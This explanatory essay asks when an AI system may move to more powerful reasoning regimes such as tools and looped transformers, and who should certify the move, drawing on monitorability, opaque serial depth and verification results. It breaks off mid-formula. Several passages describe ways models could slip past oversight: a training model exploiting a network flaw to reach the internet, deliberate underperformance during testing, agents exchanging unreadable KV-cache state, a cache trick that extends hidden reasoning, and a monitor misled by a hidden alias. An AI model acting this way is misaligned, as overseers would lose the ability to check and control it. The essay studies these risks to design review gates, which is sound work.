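# When an AI system may move to more powerful reasoning, and who should certify the move

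## What counts as a more powerful reasoning regime

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The way the developer built the system and what the developer lets it do determine how much computation goes into an answer and where that computation happens. Some models answer immediately. Others write out their working first, or spend hours using software tools before they report back. Some newer designs repeat part of their internal computation several times without writing anything down. A reasoning regime is the way a system is allowed to compute an answer. Moving up means letting a system use a more powerful regime than the one already approved.

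Moving to a more powerful reasoning regime tends to make a system more useful, but it can also make the system's work harder to check. This is the reason for a gate, a decision point at which someone must accept stated evidence before the move may go ahead. A certifier is the person or body that attests that the evidence meets the stated criteria. Developers have begun to propose similar gates. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass successive capability thresholds. The first test would concern how well people can monitor the models. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants rival developers to agree on limits they will not cross until monitoring reaches a concrete milestone, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Both proposals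 tie the gate to a model's overall capability. A change in how the model reasons is a narrower trigger, and identifying one takes some care.

### From one pass to long tasks

Suppose a programmer runs a web shop whose checkout sometimes charges the wrong amount, and she asks a coding assistant to find the fault.

The assistant is almost certainly a transformer, the design that underlies nearly all frontier models. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers that represent the text so far, transforms them using values fixed in training, and passes the result to the next layer. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it ends in a prediction of the next token. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, modern frontier models probably have around 100 layers. This is an estimate because OpenAI, for one, has not disclosed its numbers.

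In the simplest regime, the assistant answers without writing out any working first. This is called "single pass", although an answer of fifty tokens still takes fifty passes. If the first token has to name the faulty function, the model has about a hundred steps of processing in which to find it. Some problems need more steps than that. The value of a variable after line ten of a program usually depends on its value after line nine, so tracing it takes many steps in sequence, and the model has to produce a token once it runs out of layers, even if it hasn't finished.

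A model can get around this limit with a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out as text before it answers or acts. Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a result worked out near the top cannot return to the bottom for further work. If the model writes the result down, the next pass can read it in from the first layer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare the written text to working memory. A model with 100 layers that writes 200 tokens of reasoning can in principle string together about 20,000 layer-steps, although it can carry results back to the first layer only through the words it writes. The assistant can now note that the discount code runs before the tax code, check what happens when a customer has two discounts, and only then name the function.

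Writing things down also lets other people read them. Korbak and colleagues argue that for hard enough tasks, a transformer has to use its chain of thought, and that by default humans can understand what it writes there. They caution that some of the relevant reasoning may never be written down, and that a model could come to use words in ways no reader can decode.

Developers first got chains of thought by prompting models to think step by step. They then began training models to reason at length, rewarding the final answer and mostly not grading the reasoning itself. These are called reasoning models, and many have an adjustable effort setting. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has settings that run from Medium through High and Extra High to Max (Raschka, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*). Raschka left the top two out of one test to save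 tokens. At a higher setting, the coding assistant might examine five suspect functions instead of stopping at the first plausible one.

Tools make a bigger difference. A harness is the software around a model that passes its text to other programs and feeds the results back. Inside a harness, the assistant can open the shop's files, run the tests, edit the code and try again when a test fails, for hours if necessary. Raschka watched Astra move the mouse on his own computer to redraw a photograph of him in a browser version of MS Paint. With tools, the assistant can reason from new information, such as a failed test, that it could not have obtained by thinking longer, but its mistakes can also affect real files.

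The nonprofit METR tracks the length of software tasks that AI models can complete in about half of attempts, where length is the time a task takes a human programmer. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 (OpenAI's first reasoning model), 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours). By May 2026 the chart had reached 16 hours. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, thinks much of the recent gain probably comes from code interpreters, verification and harnesses, and less from larger models. He may well be right, but the chart can't be used to check, because it scores each model together with the software around it.

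### Reasoning that leaves no text

In every regime so far, a model has to write out some of a long line of reasoning as text from time to time. Latent reasoning removes that need by carrying several steps of reasoning in the model's internal numbers instead of writing them out. The most common method is recurrent depth, an architecture that passes internal results through the same layers several times before it produces text. Engineers also call such a model a looped transformer.

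Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer transformer in which the output of layer 3 goes back into layer 2, so that the data pass through those two layers three times before reaching layer 4. The data follow the route 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, so a model that stores only four layers does eight layers of processing. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) makes the general point that looping separates computational depth from parameter count, which is the number of values fixed by training. With such loops, the coding assistant could trace the discount through several functions internally and write down only the name of the faulty one.

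Unlike extra layers, loops add no room for knowledge, because they only reuse the existing layers. They also use computation. If the total is fixed, every additional loop per token leaves fewer tokens for the written chain of thought, so a developer has to choose between improving each token and generating more of them. Astral Codex Ten suggests this is probably why OpenAI loops a few times and not a thousand. The main real case is Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that it uses recurrent depth, and OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited how much it does so.

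### Three changes that look alike

The programmer sees only that her assistant has improved. The developer may have trained a better model and run it as before. The programmer may have turned the dial from Medium to Max, which uses more computation in the same regime. Or the developer may have given the assistant a harness or loops, which changes the regime.

OpenAI's own figures show why the difference between a better model and a new regime matters in practice. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki separates making a model from the later work of drawing out what it can do. Pretraining teaches the network to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and perplexity measures how well it predicts, with lower scores being better. Prompting, finetuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) come afterwards. The logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's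 main test set was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since gone below 0.8. The fall was far from steady. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, though they are almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. METR's chart puts GPT-4 at 4 minutes and GPT-5.2 at roughly 6 hours.

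Caution is warranted because there are few held-out test data, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens along the way, and work after pretraining includes much besides the new regime. Even so, a gate that checked only the quality of the underlying model would have let reasoning models through. The changes also reinforce each other. Pachocki writes that GPT-4's skill with chains of thought prompted OpenAI to build reasoning models.

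It is harder to distinguish a new regime from more computation. Pachocki's defence of Astra, as Astral Codex Ten reconstructs it, is that a loop conceals no more than extra layers would, and developers have been adding layers for years without complaint. That seems correct as far as it goes, since a 100-layer model looped ten times and a 1,000-layer model without loops can both think for a thousand steps before they write anything. A gate should therefore depend on how long a model can compute between readable steps, rather than on whether it is recurrent. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) defines a measure of this, and *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) presents a later variant that a developer can calculate before training begins.

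### Why the order is loose

The regimes can't be ranked on a single scale, because a system can improve in one respect while staying the same or getting worse in another. An assistant with tools and little written reasoning can find a bug by trial and error that a long chain of thought would miss, and the reverse also happens. Looped networks of modest size have solved Sudoku and maze puzzles but would be unsuited to running a web shop.

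Whoever judges whether a model's intermediate work is readable can largely decide whether a change counts as a move to more powerful reasoning. DiffusionGemma, a relative of Google's Gemma models, refines a whole block of text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right as an ordinary model does. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) estimates how much hidden computation it can do. The upper bound is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma model if the intermediate drafts count as unreadable, and 1.1 times if they count as readable. The model and its finished text are the same in both cases, and the paper finds the text similar in character to an ordinary model's.

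### What a gate looks at

Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect or predict a system's behaviour from its reasoning and actions. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a narrower sense that covers only the written reasoning. In this sense, a model is monitorable if, whenever it carries out a harmful action that takes some thought, the incriminating thought appears in the text in a form a monitor can read.

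Verification coverage is a different quantity, which measures how much of what a system does can be reached by an independent check that is able to find errors. The Verification Coverage profile, a six-part yes-or-no report from May 2026, is one attempt to record it. In the web shop, an assistant's reasoning can be open while its results are unchecked, as when it explains every edit in plain English but nobody has written a test for the checkout. Coverage can also be good where reasoning is hidden. A looped assistant that explains nothing might work under a test suite that tries every combination of discount and tax. Its prices would be well covered, but the price tests would not show whether it had also copied the customer list somewhere.

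One way to put such evidence together is a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. They trace the practice to safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) adopts the term for training runs but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

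Some companies already have a kind of internal gate. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, one report covers whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, and another covers how well the safeguards work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes a recommendation, which leadership may accept or reject. A board committee oversees the decision. The company therefore supplies the evidence, judges it and has a financial stake in the result.

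### Four points of permission

"May this system move up?" is really several questions, because the danger changes with what the system can reach.

Permission to train comes earliest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that older company frameworks dealt mainly with the release of finished models, as The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reported in September 2026. But such frameworks also covered development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before safeguards are in place, and OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches its Critical threshold. A later incident strengthened the case for requiring permission at this stage. On September 20, 2026, a model still in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network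 settings and gained limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Recurrent depth is a further reason to decide early, because the loops are part of the architecture and a developer who has paid for a long training run will be reluctant to discard the result.

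The next step is internal use. OpenAI staff can connect a model to the internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal infrastructure, so a model may already have wide access before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, with a safety review before a model advances. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company added an alignment evaluation for GPT-6.1 Astra that could block internal use. The more familiar decision is whether to release a model, and OpenAI held Astra back.

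Whether a system may act without supervision is a separate question at each of these stages. The programmer may be glad to have the assistant propose a repair and still refuse to let it change the live checkout while she sleeps. At the extreme, OpenAI has stated that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, until it can be done safely (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*). Evidence that settles one of these questions may be nearly worthless for another. A sealed training environment with no internet connection is a decent argument for allowing a training run, but it has no bearing on the live checkout, where the system would no longer be sealed off.

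No single field covers this whole topic. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies what different kinds of machine can compute, has results on what written steps and loops add to what a model can compute. Monitorability research tests what overseers can still see, and has recently been extended to looped models, as in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026). Work on safety cases concerns how to argue from evidence to a decision, and the older field of audit and certification concerns who may certify whom, and on what terms. Together, these fields bear on what evidence a developer should have to produce before its system moves to more powerful reasoning, and who should judge whether that evidence is good enough.

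## How to tell whether a change makes inference more expressive

To decide whether a change should trigger the gate, a reviewer needs to know whether it has made inference more expressive. Expressiveness is the range of problems a form of inference can solve in principle, whatever its speed or accuracy in practice. Triggering the gate on every improvement would hold up ordinary retraining, while triggering it only when benchmark scores jump could miss a new regime that the developer had not yet learned to exploit. Complexity theorists have proved a good deal about the expressiveness of transformers, but their theorems concern idealised networks and inputs of unlimited length, so anyone applying them to a product must first work out how they carry over.

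### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, studied how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of tokens it may write before it answers. They considered yes-or-no questions about an input of length n and let the number of written tokens grow with n at different rates. For an input of 1,000 tokens, logarithmic growth allows about 10 written tokens, linear growth 1,000, and quadratic growth a million.

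Without written steps, a transformer can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit of fixed depth can solve these problems for inputs of any length, if it can use many gates in parallel and each gate can test whether most of its inputs are on. For example, checking whether more than half the boxes on a form are ticked is in TC⁰, because the boxes don't have to be checked one after another.

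Tracking five cups through a long series of shuffles is different, since each shuffle acts on the result of the one before. It is among the hardest problems in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by simple circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Deciding whether a traveller can get from one station to another on a map of one-way lines is among the hardest problems in NL, the class a machine can solve by guessing at each step while using very little memory. If every line runs both ways, the machine doesn't need to guess, and the problem falls in a smaller class, L. The largest class that matters here is P, which contains every problem an ordinary algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the input's length. One of its hardest problems is deciding whether a conclusion follows from a list of rules of the form "if A and B, then C".

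Nobody has proved that these classes are really distinct. Every "cannot" below therefore rests on conjectures, though nearly all complexity theorists believe them.

A logarithmic number of written steps adds almost nothing to what a transformer can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a transformer with that many steps can solve only problems in L, and they could not find a problem where the steps helped. Their later work on depth tightens the bound to TC⁰, the same as with no steps. With a linear number of steps, a transformer can track the cups and, more generally, solve any problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve in one pass over the input. With a quadratic number, it can solve the one-way map. If the number of steps can be any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

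These results come from one chain of inclusions. Write TIME(t) for the problems a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape) can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) for the problems some transformer can solve with about t written tokens. Then, ignoring logarithmic factors on the right,

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²).

A transformer can carry out at least one step of a Turing machine's computation for each token it writes. In the proof, the transformer imitates the machine by writing one token per step, which records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the tape, the transformer adds up all the past moves to get the current position, then looks back to the last token written there. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, adds that a transformer can simulate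 any Turing machine if its chain of thought has no length limit.

The imitation requires a partly idealised transformer. Numerical precision has to grow slowly with the length of the text. Attention, the operation by which a transformer looks back at earlier tokens, has to split its weight evenly among the best-matching tokens and ignore the rest. A position may look at earlier positions but not at itself, and each layer must be able to select part of its input before rescaling it. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) uses much the same idealised model. Of these assumptions, the limits on the right-hand side need only the precision bound. The results also concern the best possible weights. They show that letting a model write at length removes a barrier, but not whether training ever finds weights that take advantage of this.

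### What loops add

Adding depth has a different effect from adding written steps. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) study transformers that repeat a block of middle layers about log₂ n times for an input of n tokens, which is about 10 times for 1,000 tokens and 20 times for a million. Such a network can track the cups and also solve the one-way map.

The map construction gets its power from repeatedly joining known routes into longer ones. The network stores a table of which pairs of stations it has connected so far, starting with the direct links. In each repetition, it connects two stations if the table already has a route from the first to some third station and from there to the second. The maximum route length it covers doubles each time, from one link to two, then four, then eight, so ten repetitions cover any route on a map of 1,000 stations. The construction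 uses a lot of workspace, with n³ blank tokens for n stations, or a billion for 1,000 stations. It also uses some attention heads that attend to later tokens, which ordinary language models don't have.

Ten loops can do something that ten written steps cannot. Adding width is an even worse substitute for depth, because a network of fixed depth stays in TC⁰ unless its width grows faster than any power of n. But a logarithmic number of loops should not be enough to solve the problem of chaining rules together, which a transformer with enough written steps can solve. Whether loops or written reasoning is more powerful therefore depends on how many of each are allowed.

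Merrill and Sabharwal also checked whether trained networks follow the theory. They trained ordinary transformers without loops on a version of the cups problem, using 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles, and recorded the longest prefix on which each network was still at least 95% accurate. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers, while doubling the network's width added only about seven tokens to it. The fits are close (r² of 0.93 and 0.98), although they use the best of several training runs at each size, and the deepest network had 24 layers. For this task at least, networks can learn close to what they can express.

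A gate tied to complexity classes would allow a model to start looping eight times on every input, because those classes depend on how depth grows with the input. The looped model still has a fixed depth, so it remains in TC⁰. The limits also don't necessarily bind at realistic sizes. By the formula in the same paper, 32 layers are enough for a map of 128 stations and 80 are enough for one of 2.1 billion, given ideal weights and the blank workspace. The theorems are still useful because they identify the resource that matters, the number of operations that have to happen one after another, which a reviewer can count directly.

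### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, David Lindner and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, provides a way to count a model's serial steps. It treats everything the model does on a task as one large circuit of connected simple operations, each taking one or two numbers. The person doing the count marks the points where a human could read the information passing through, such as the tokens of a chain of thought. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between marked points in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function.

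The definition uses circuits because "layer" is vague, and a developer could change the number of layers by redrawing the diagram. It limits the circuit's size because a shallow circuit could otherwise compute any function as an enormous lookup table.

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, but the depth of any circuit that computes the function is an upper bound on the minimum, and the network's own code describes one such circuit. Adding k numbers takes about log₂ k sequential steps, because pairs can be added in parallel, then pairs of pairs. The DeepMind paper works through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies (1) and applies a simple function to each result (1), for a depth of 2. The second multiplies (1), adds four numbers (2) and applies the function (1), for a depth of 4. The output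 multiplies (1) and adds four numbers (2), for a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9.

At their maximum context lengths, Google's Gemma 3 models have hand-calculated upper bounds on depth of 4,490 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. Depth grows much more slowly than size. The researchers also released a calculator that takes seconds instead of hours, but its bounds are about 28% too high.

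*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, from the nonprofit Redwood Research, keeps the idea but changes some of the rules. It allows each operation to be any function of two 32-bit values and caps the circuit at 10²⁶ operations. It also replaces the open question of what a human could read with a test of how the developer built the model. A point in the circuit counts as readable if the model learned to produce its outputs there through pretraining on human-understandable material, the developer has not added new kinds of output since, and nobody has modified the model to treat those outputs as another kind of data. A model fails this test if it reasons in invented tokens or passes on blends of several words at once.

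A model's calculated depth depends heavily on the rules used. The smallest Gemma 3 model has a depth of 1,954 under Redwood's rules and 4,490 under DeepMind's. Redwood reports that no open-weight model with an ordinary chain of thought exceeds 17,000, yet *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* gives 21,235 for an ordinary Gemma 4 model, using the DeepMind calculator. A depth is therefore close to meaningless on its own. Redwood suggests that developers with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's, using the same method for both.

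For a standard transformer, Redwood gives an approximate formula. With L layers, internal vectors of d numbers and a context of S tokens,

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where the brackets mean rounding up. Consider a toy model, which corresponds to no real product, with 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens. The logarithms are 13 and 17, so each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86.

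| Toy model | Calculation | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 layers, passed once per token | 100 × 86 | 8,600 |
| The same, with 1,000 tokens of written reasoning | 100 × 86 | 8,600 |
| Only the middle 20 layers looped eight times | (80 + 160) × 86 | 20,640 |
| All 100 layers looped eight times | 800 × 86 | 68,800 |
| 800 separate layers, passed once | 800 × 86 | 68,800 |
| 100 layers, with 1,000 steps of latent reasoning | 1,000 × 8,600 | 8,600,000 |

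Written reasoning adds no depth, because every token is a readable intermediate step. Looping the whole stack multiplies the depth by eight, to about four times that of the deepest open model. A developer could advertise "eight loops" in either of the looped rows, though one is more than three times as deep as the other, so the number of loops is a poor measure to use in a rule. Ordinary growth is slow by comparison. Doubling the context adds 100 to the toy model's depth, and doubling the width adds 400. Redwood estimates that if training compute continues to grow fivefold a year, the depth of standard transformers will increase by about 22% a year. At that rate, an eightfold increase would take roughly ten years.

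This ratio is a much better trigger than a complexity class because a reviewer can calculate it before training starts, and it separates the fully looped toy model from its single-pass version by a wide margin. The threshold is still a matter of judgement, since the theory provides no basis for treating a threefold increase as dangerous and a twofold one as safe.

### What depth leaves out

Depth measures how much room a model has for unseen reasoning, whether or not the model uses it. The published values are upper bounds, so a low value is more informative than a high one. A low value means that long reasoning has to appear in the text, while a high value may come from steps that do nothing of interest. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, runs a repetitive rescaling procedure twice in each of its 61 layers. Each run adds 100 to the depth, for a total of 12,200, but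 it handles only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it could hardly be used for hidden planning. Redwood calls this a flaw in its own definition of depth.

The opposite error, in which the trigger does not fire even though people can read less of a model's reasoning than before, is more worrying. If reinforcement learning gradually turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the depth does not change, because the tokens still count as readable based on their origin. Redwood accepts this deliberately, since a measure that depended on how the text turned out could not guide a decision before training. The depth also stays the same if a developer trains a model to compress several written steps into one forward pass.

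Opaque serial depth also misses much of the communication between agents. Transformers store intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache and use them when processing later tokens. Suppose a hundred copies of a model work together and pass each other parts of this cache instead of messages in English. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) points out that they could then exchange a great deal of information that no overseer can read, while the longest path through the combined system, which is what the measure tracks, grows only a little. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* suggests also measuring the total amount of computation in any group of models linked by unreadable channels, which would make a switch from text to shared internal state immediately apparent.

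The cache can also cause trouble inside a single looped model. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model that loops at most 10 times per token but saves memory by keeping only five cache slots, so the sixth loop overwrites the slot from the first. A later token's first loop can then read the result of an earlier token's sixth loop, continue the computation, and store the result for the next token. The reasoning can continue for as long as the model produces text, even if that text is filler. A correct calculation of opaque depth would show this, because the path grows with every token, but a certifier who asked only for the maximum number of loops would miss it.

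### Ability without written reasoning

One could instead test more directly what a model can do when it has to answer without writing out its reasoning. The raw score wouldn't work as a trigger, because a better model will usually do better at everything. In the same proposal on reporting architecture, Redwood Research suggests calculating the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score, both with and without written reasoning, and comparing how fast the two scores grow.

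Suppose, with invented numbers, that past models gained 4 points without written reasoning for every 10 points they gained overall. A new model that gained 10 points overall and 9 without written reasoning would have moved much of its reasoning out of the written text, whatever its architecture. This comparison would also detect compressed reasoning, which measuring depth would not.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, finds that the length of task models can complete with no chain of thought has doubled roughly every year. METR's overall measure has doubled every few months. The two use different tasks, so the exact ratio isn't very informative, but the gap is consistent with the idea that much of the recent progress has depended on reasoning in readable text. An earlier attempt, Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time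 horizon*, used easy maths problems and is less reliable because a language model estimated how long each problem would take a person.

The main difficulty is elicitation, or getting a model to show what it can do. A model told to answer at once may not use its full ability, and a capable one might underperform on purpose. Testers can fine-tune it on similar problems to bring out its ability, but with enough fine-tuning they will be teaching it something new, and there is no agreed standard for when to stop. The test also needs a finished model, so depth is the natural measure for permission to train, while ability without written reasoning suits the later decisions about internal use and release. If a developer reports a modest depth and then finds a sharp rise in ability without written reasoning, the depth calculation missed something.

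### Solving more problems or finding solutions faster

Both measures concern the model, but an update to the web-shop assistant's harness, or to the tests that decide whether a repair counts, can also raise its score. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) provides terms for classifying such updates.

Lu describes a system by the task it has to do, the records of work its rules permit, and the final check that accepts or rejects the result. Support is any extra help the rules allow, such as a hint or an additional editing permission, and some of it is on by default. Native reach is the set of tasks that have an accepted solution using the default support alone. The closure frontier is the set of tasks that have an accepted solution using any support the rules permit. Suppose the assistant may normally edit only the discount code, may also edit the tax code if the programmer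 ticks a box, and may never touch the payment system. Faults it can repair in the discount code are within its native reach. Faults that require editing the tax code are outside its native reach but within the frontier, and faults in the payment system are beyond the frontier. Both definitions require only that a solution exists, even if the assistant would never find it.

The containment theorem compares an old system with its successor under two conditions. First, for any given record of work, the successor's check accepts only tasks that the old check would also have accepted. Second, the old rules would have permitted, with some support, every record the successor may produce by default. If both conditions hold, everything in the successor's native reach was already inside the old frontier, because any accepted record would also have been a solution under the old system. The theorem is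 elementary, as Lu says, but it means that anyone who claims a real expansion has to point to a record the old rules would have forbidden or a result the old check would have refused. Merely moving a check from the harness to the final test, or back, changes neither the permitted records nor the accepted results, so reorganising the software in this way is not new capability.

Ticking the tax box by default would enlarge the assistant's native reach but not its frontier, since nothing new would become possible. The assistant's score might well rise, because repairs that used to need the programmer's attention would now happen without it.

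Lu illustrates the difference with a small experiment in program repair. Each program takes eight true-or-false inputs and combines them in a fixed tree of seven operations, each of which is AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one of its two inputs is true). All seven start as AND. The target is a table of the correct output for each of the 256 possible combinations of inputs, and the repairer has to change the operations until the program matches it. A repairer that may edit only the four operations next to the inputs can reach 3⁴ = 81 different targets, while one that may edit all seven can reach 3⁷ = 2,187.

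Two search methods try candidate programs in the same order. The blind search submits each one to the verifier until one passes. When the verifier rejects a program, it returns an input on which the program went wrong, and the guided search skips any later candidate that would fail on an input it has already seen. With full permissions, the blind search needs 1,094 verifier calls on average and the guided search needs 10.42. Both reach all 2,187 targets, because a true counterexample never rules out a correct program. The guided search therefore uses fewer calls to solve the same set of problems. On a test that allowed only 35 calls, this would look like a leap in capability, because the guided search would solve everything and the blind search would solve very little.

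The permission change is the opposite case. One target function should return true when the first four inputs are all true or the last four are all true. AND, OR and XOR all return false when both their inputs are false, so when the last four inputs are false, their branch can only return false. Under the old permissions the final operation must be AND, so the system returns false even when the first four inputs are all true, and no search method can fix this. The new permissions allow the final operation to be changed to OR, which solves the problem. Yet the guided search needs more calls on average after the expansion (10.42 against 5.56) because it has more candidates to consider, so a system can become more expressive and still do worse on a test that allows few calls.

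This experiment used no neural network. The programs are tiny, the verifier is perfect, and the guided search saves only verifier calls, because it still has to look through its candidates locally. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about how much either kind of update would affect a language model. It does show that a higher score alone cannot establish a new regime, a logical point that holds for any system.

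When the check is imperfect, a higher score may not show any improvement. Lu gives the example of a wrong answer that a randomised checker accepts a quarter of the time. If the system gets three tries and needs to pass only once, the wrong answer passes with probability 37/64, or about 58%. If it needs to pass a majority of the three, the probability falls to 5/32, or about 16%. An assistant that was newly allowed to resubmit its repairs until one passed would score higher even if its repairs were no better.

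Lu's sets also miss some changes, because they depend on the rules and the final check. Swapping the assistant's model for one that loops eight times makes the opaque depth eight times as great but leaves both sets unchanged. Giving the old model permission to edit the payment system changes the sets but not the opaque depth. A gate that checks only one of these measures will not detect the other kind of change.

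Proving an expansion outside a toy world is also hard. Lu requires evidence that excludes every solution the old rules allowed, and in the web shop nobody could rule out that some permitted edit to the discount code would have fixed a given fault. A review gate doesn't require that proof. The developer knows when the assistant gained access to the payment system and can calculate a new architecture's depth before training it, so either the new access or the new depth can trigger a review before there are any scores to dispute.

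## What verification coverage measures and where it runs out

Once a change triggers a review, the reviewer has to find out how much of the system's work can be checked independently. A proof beforehand that the new system will never go wrong would be ideal, but logicians have known since the 1930s that no general method can produce such proofs for arbitrary programs. Recent papers apply the same reasoning to AI. Their results are easy to overstate, because they still allow most of what a certifier would want to do.

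### What nobody can check in advance

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no AI system can have all three properties in the title. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if, whenever a person can solve a problem and prove the solution correct, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

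Suppose the system is a verifier that judges whether a given program always finishes. In the simplest case, the verifier itself always finishes and gives the same answer every time. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that begins by running the verifier on the program's own code. If the verifier answers that the program always finishes, the program runs forever. If the verifier answers anything else, the program stops at once. An accurate verifier can't give the first answer, because doing so would make that answer false, so the program stops. The verifier has to answer "don't know," even though anyone who trusts its accuracy can use this argument to prove in a few lines that the program stops.

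The same argument applies to whether a program ever enters a state that someone has listed as harmful, as long as the verifier always finishes and never enters such a state itself. Letting the verifier give probabilities that only have to be right to within 0.25 doesn't help, because there is still a program that provably stops at least 99% of the time and on which the verifier always abstains.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because a single contrived program is enough to disqualify a system from human-level reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that the system could still solve a vast number of interesting cases. The human proof also fails if the verifier makes mistakes. A verifier good enough to rely on will sometimes decline to answer, so the gate's rules have to state what happens then, for example that the move waits until a person has looked at the case.

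*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) shows that no algorithm can always determine from a system's description whether the system will keep its goal forever. The proof uses a system that runs another program in the background, one instruction at a time. The system pursues its assigned goal until the background program finishes, then switches permanently to a different goal. Predicting whether the system will switch therefore requires predicting whether the background program will finish, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that for every program. Combining several verifiers doesn't help, because a single computer could run them all.

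This theorem doesn't cover a certifier who may abstain, or who accepts only systems built to be easy to analyse. It also assumes unlimited memory and running time. Li and colleagues note that anyone can check a fixed number of steps by simulating them, but that can be slow. In a time-limited version of their argument, Panigrahy and Sharan describe a program with a short proof that it will not stop within T steps. An accurate verifier has to answer "don't know" about this program unless the verifier itself runs for nearly T steps, so in the worst case, checking a long run in advance takes about as long as the run.

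A certifier can also accept good odds, rather than certainty, that the work between checks is correct. If each unit of work is correct with probability at least p, given that the earlier ones were, then a stretch of L units is entirely correct with probability at least p^L. Li and colleagues use this to space checkpoints. In the web shop, one round of editing and testing could count as a unit. If p is 0.95 and the programmer wants at least an even chance that a stretch contains no errors, she can go 13 rounds between checks, since 0.95¹³ is about 0.51. For a 90% chance, she can go only two. If p is 0.99, she can go 68 rounds and still have an even chance. Better reasoning may therefore justify longer stretches, but someone has to measure p again under the new regime first.

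Another result in the same paper probably matters more in practice, because it doesn't depend on infinite runs. Li and colleagues consider a coding agent that updates a service through an alias, a label that a hidden setting connects to either the right service or the wrong one. The agent's log looks the same in both cases, so a monitor that reads only the log has to give the same verdict in both and gets one of them wrong. Ten monitors reading the same log would do no better. One fact from outside the log, such as an authenticated record of where the alias pointed, would be enough to tell the two cases apart. The number of monitors is therefore a poor measure of how well anyone is checking a system.

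Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, proposes a more sweeping limit. A system's certainty, C, is one minus its probability of error on its worst input. Its scope, S, is the Kolmogorov complexity of its possible inputs plus that of its possible outputs, where Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that can generate something. Floridi conjectures that for every sufficiently expressive AI system,

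C × S ≤ k,

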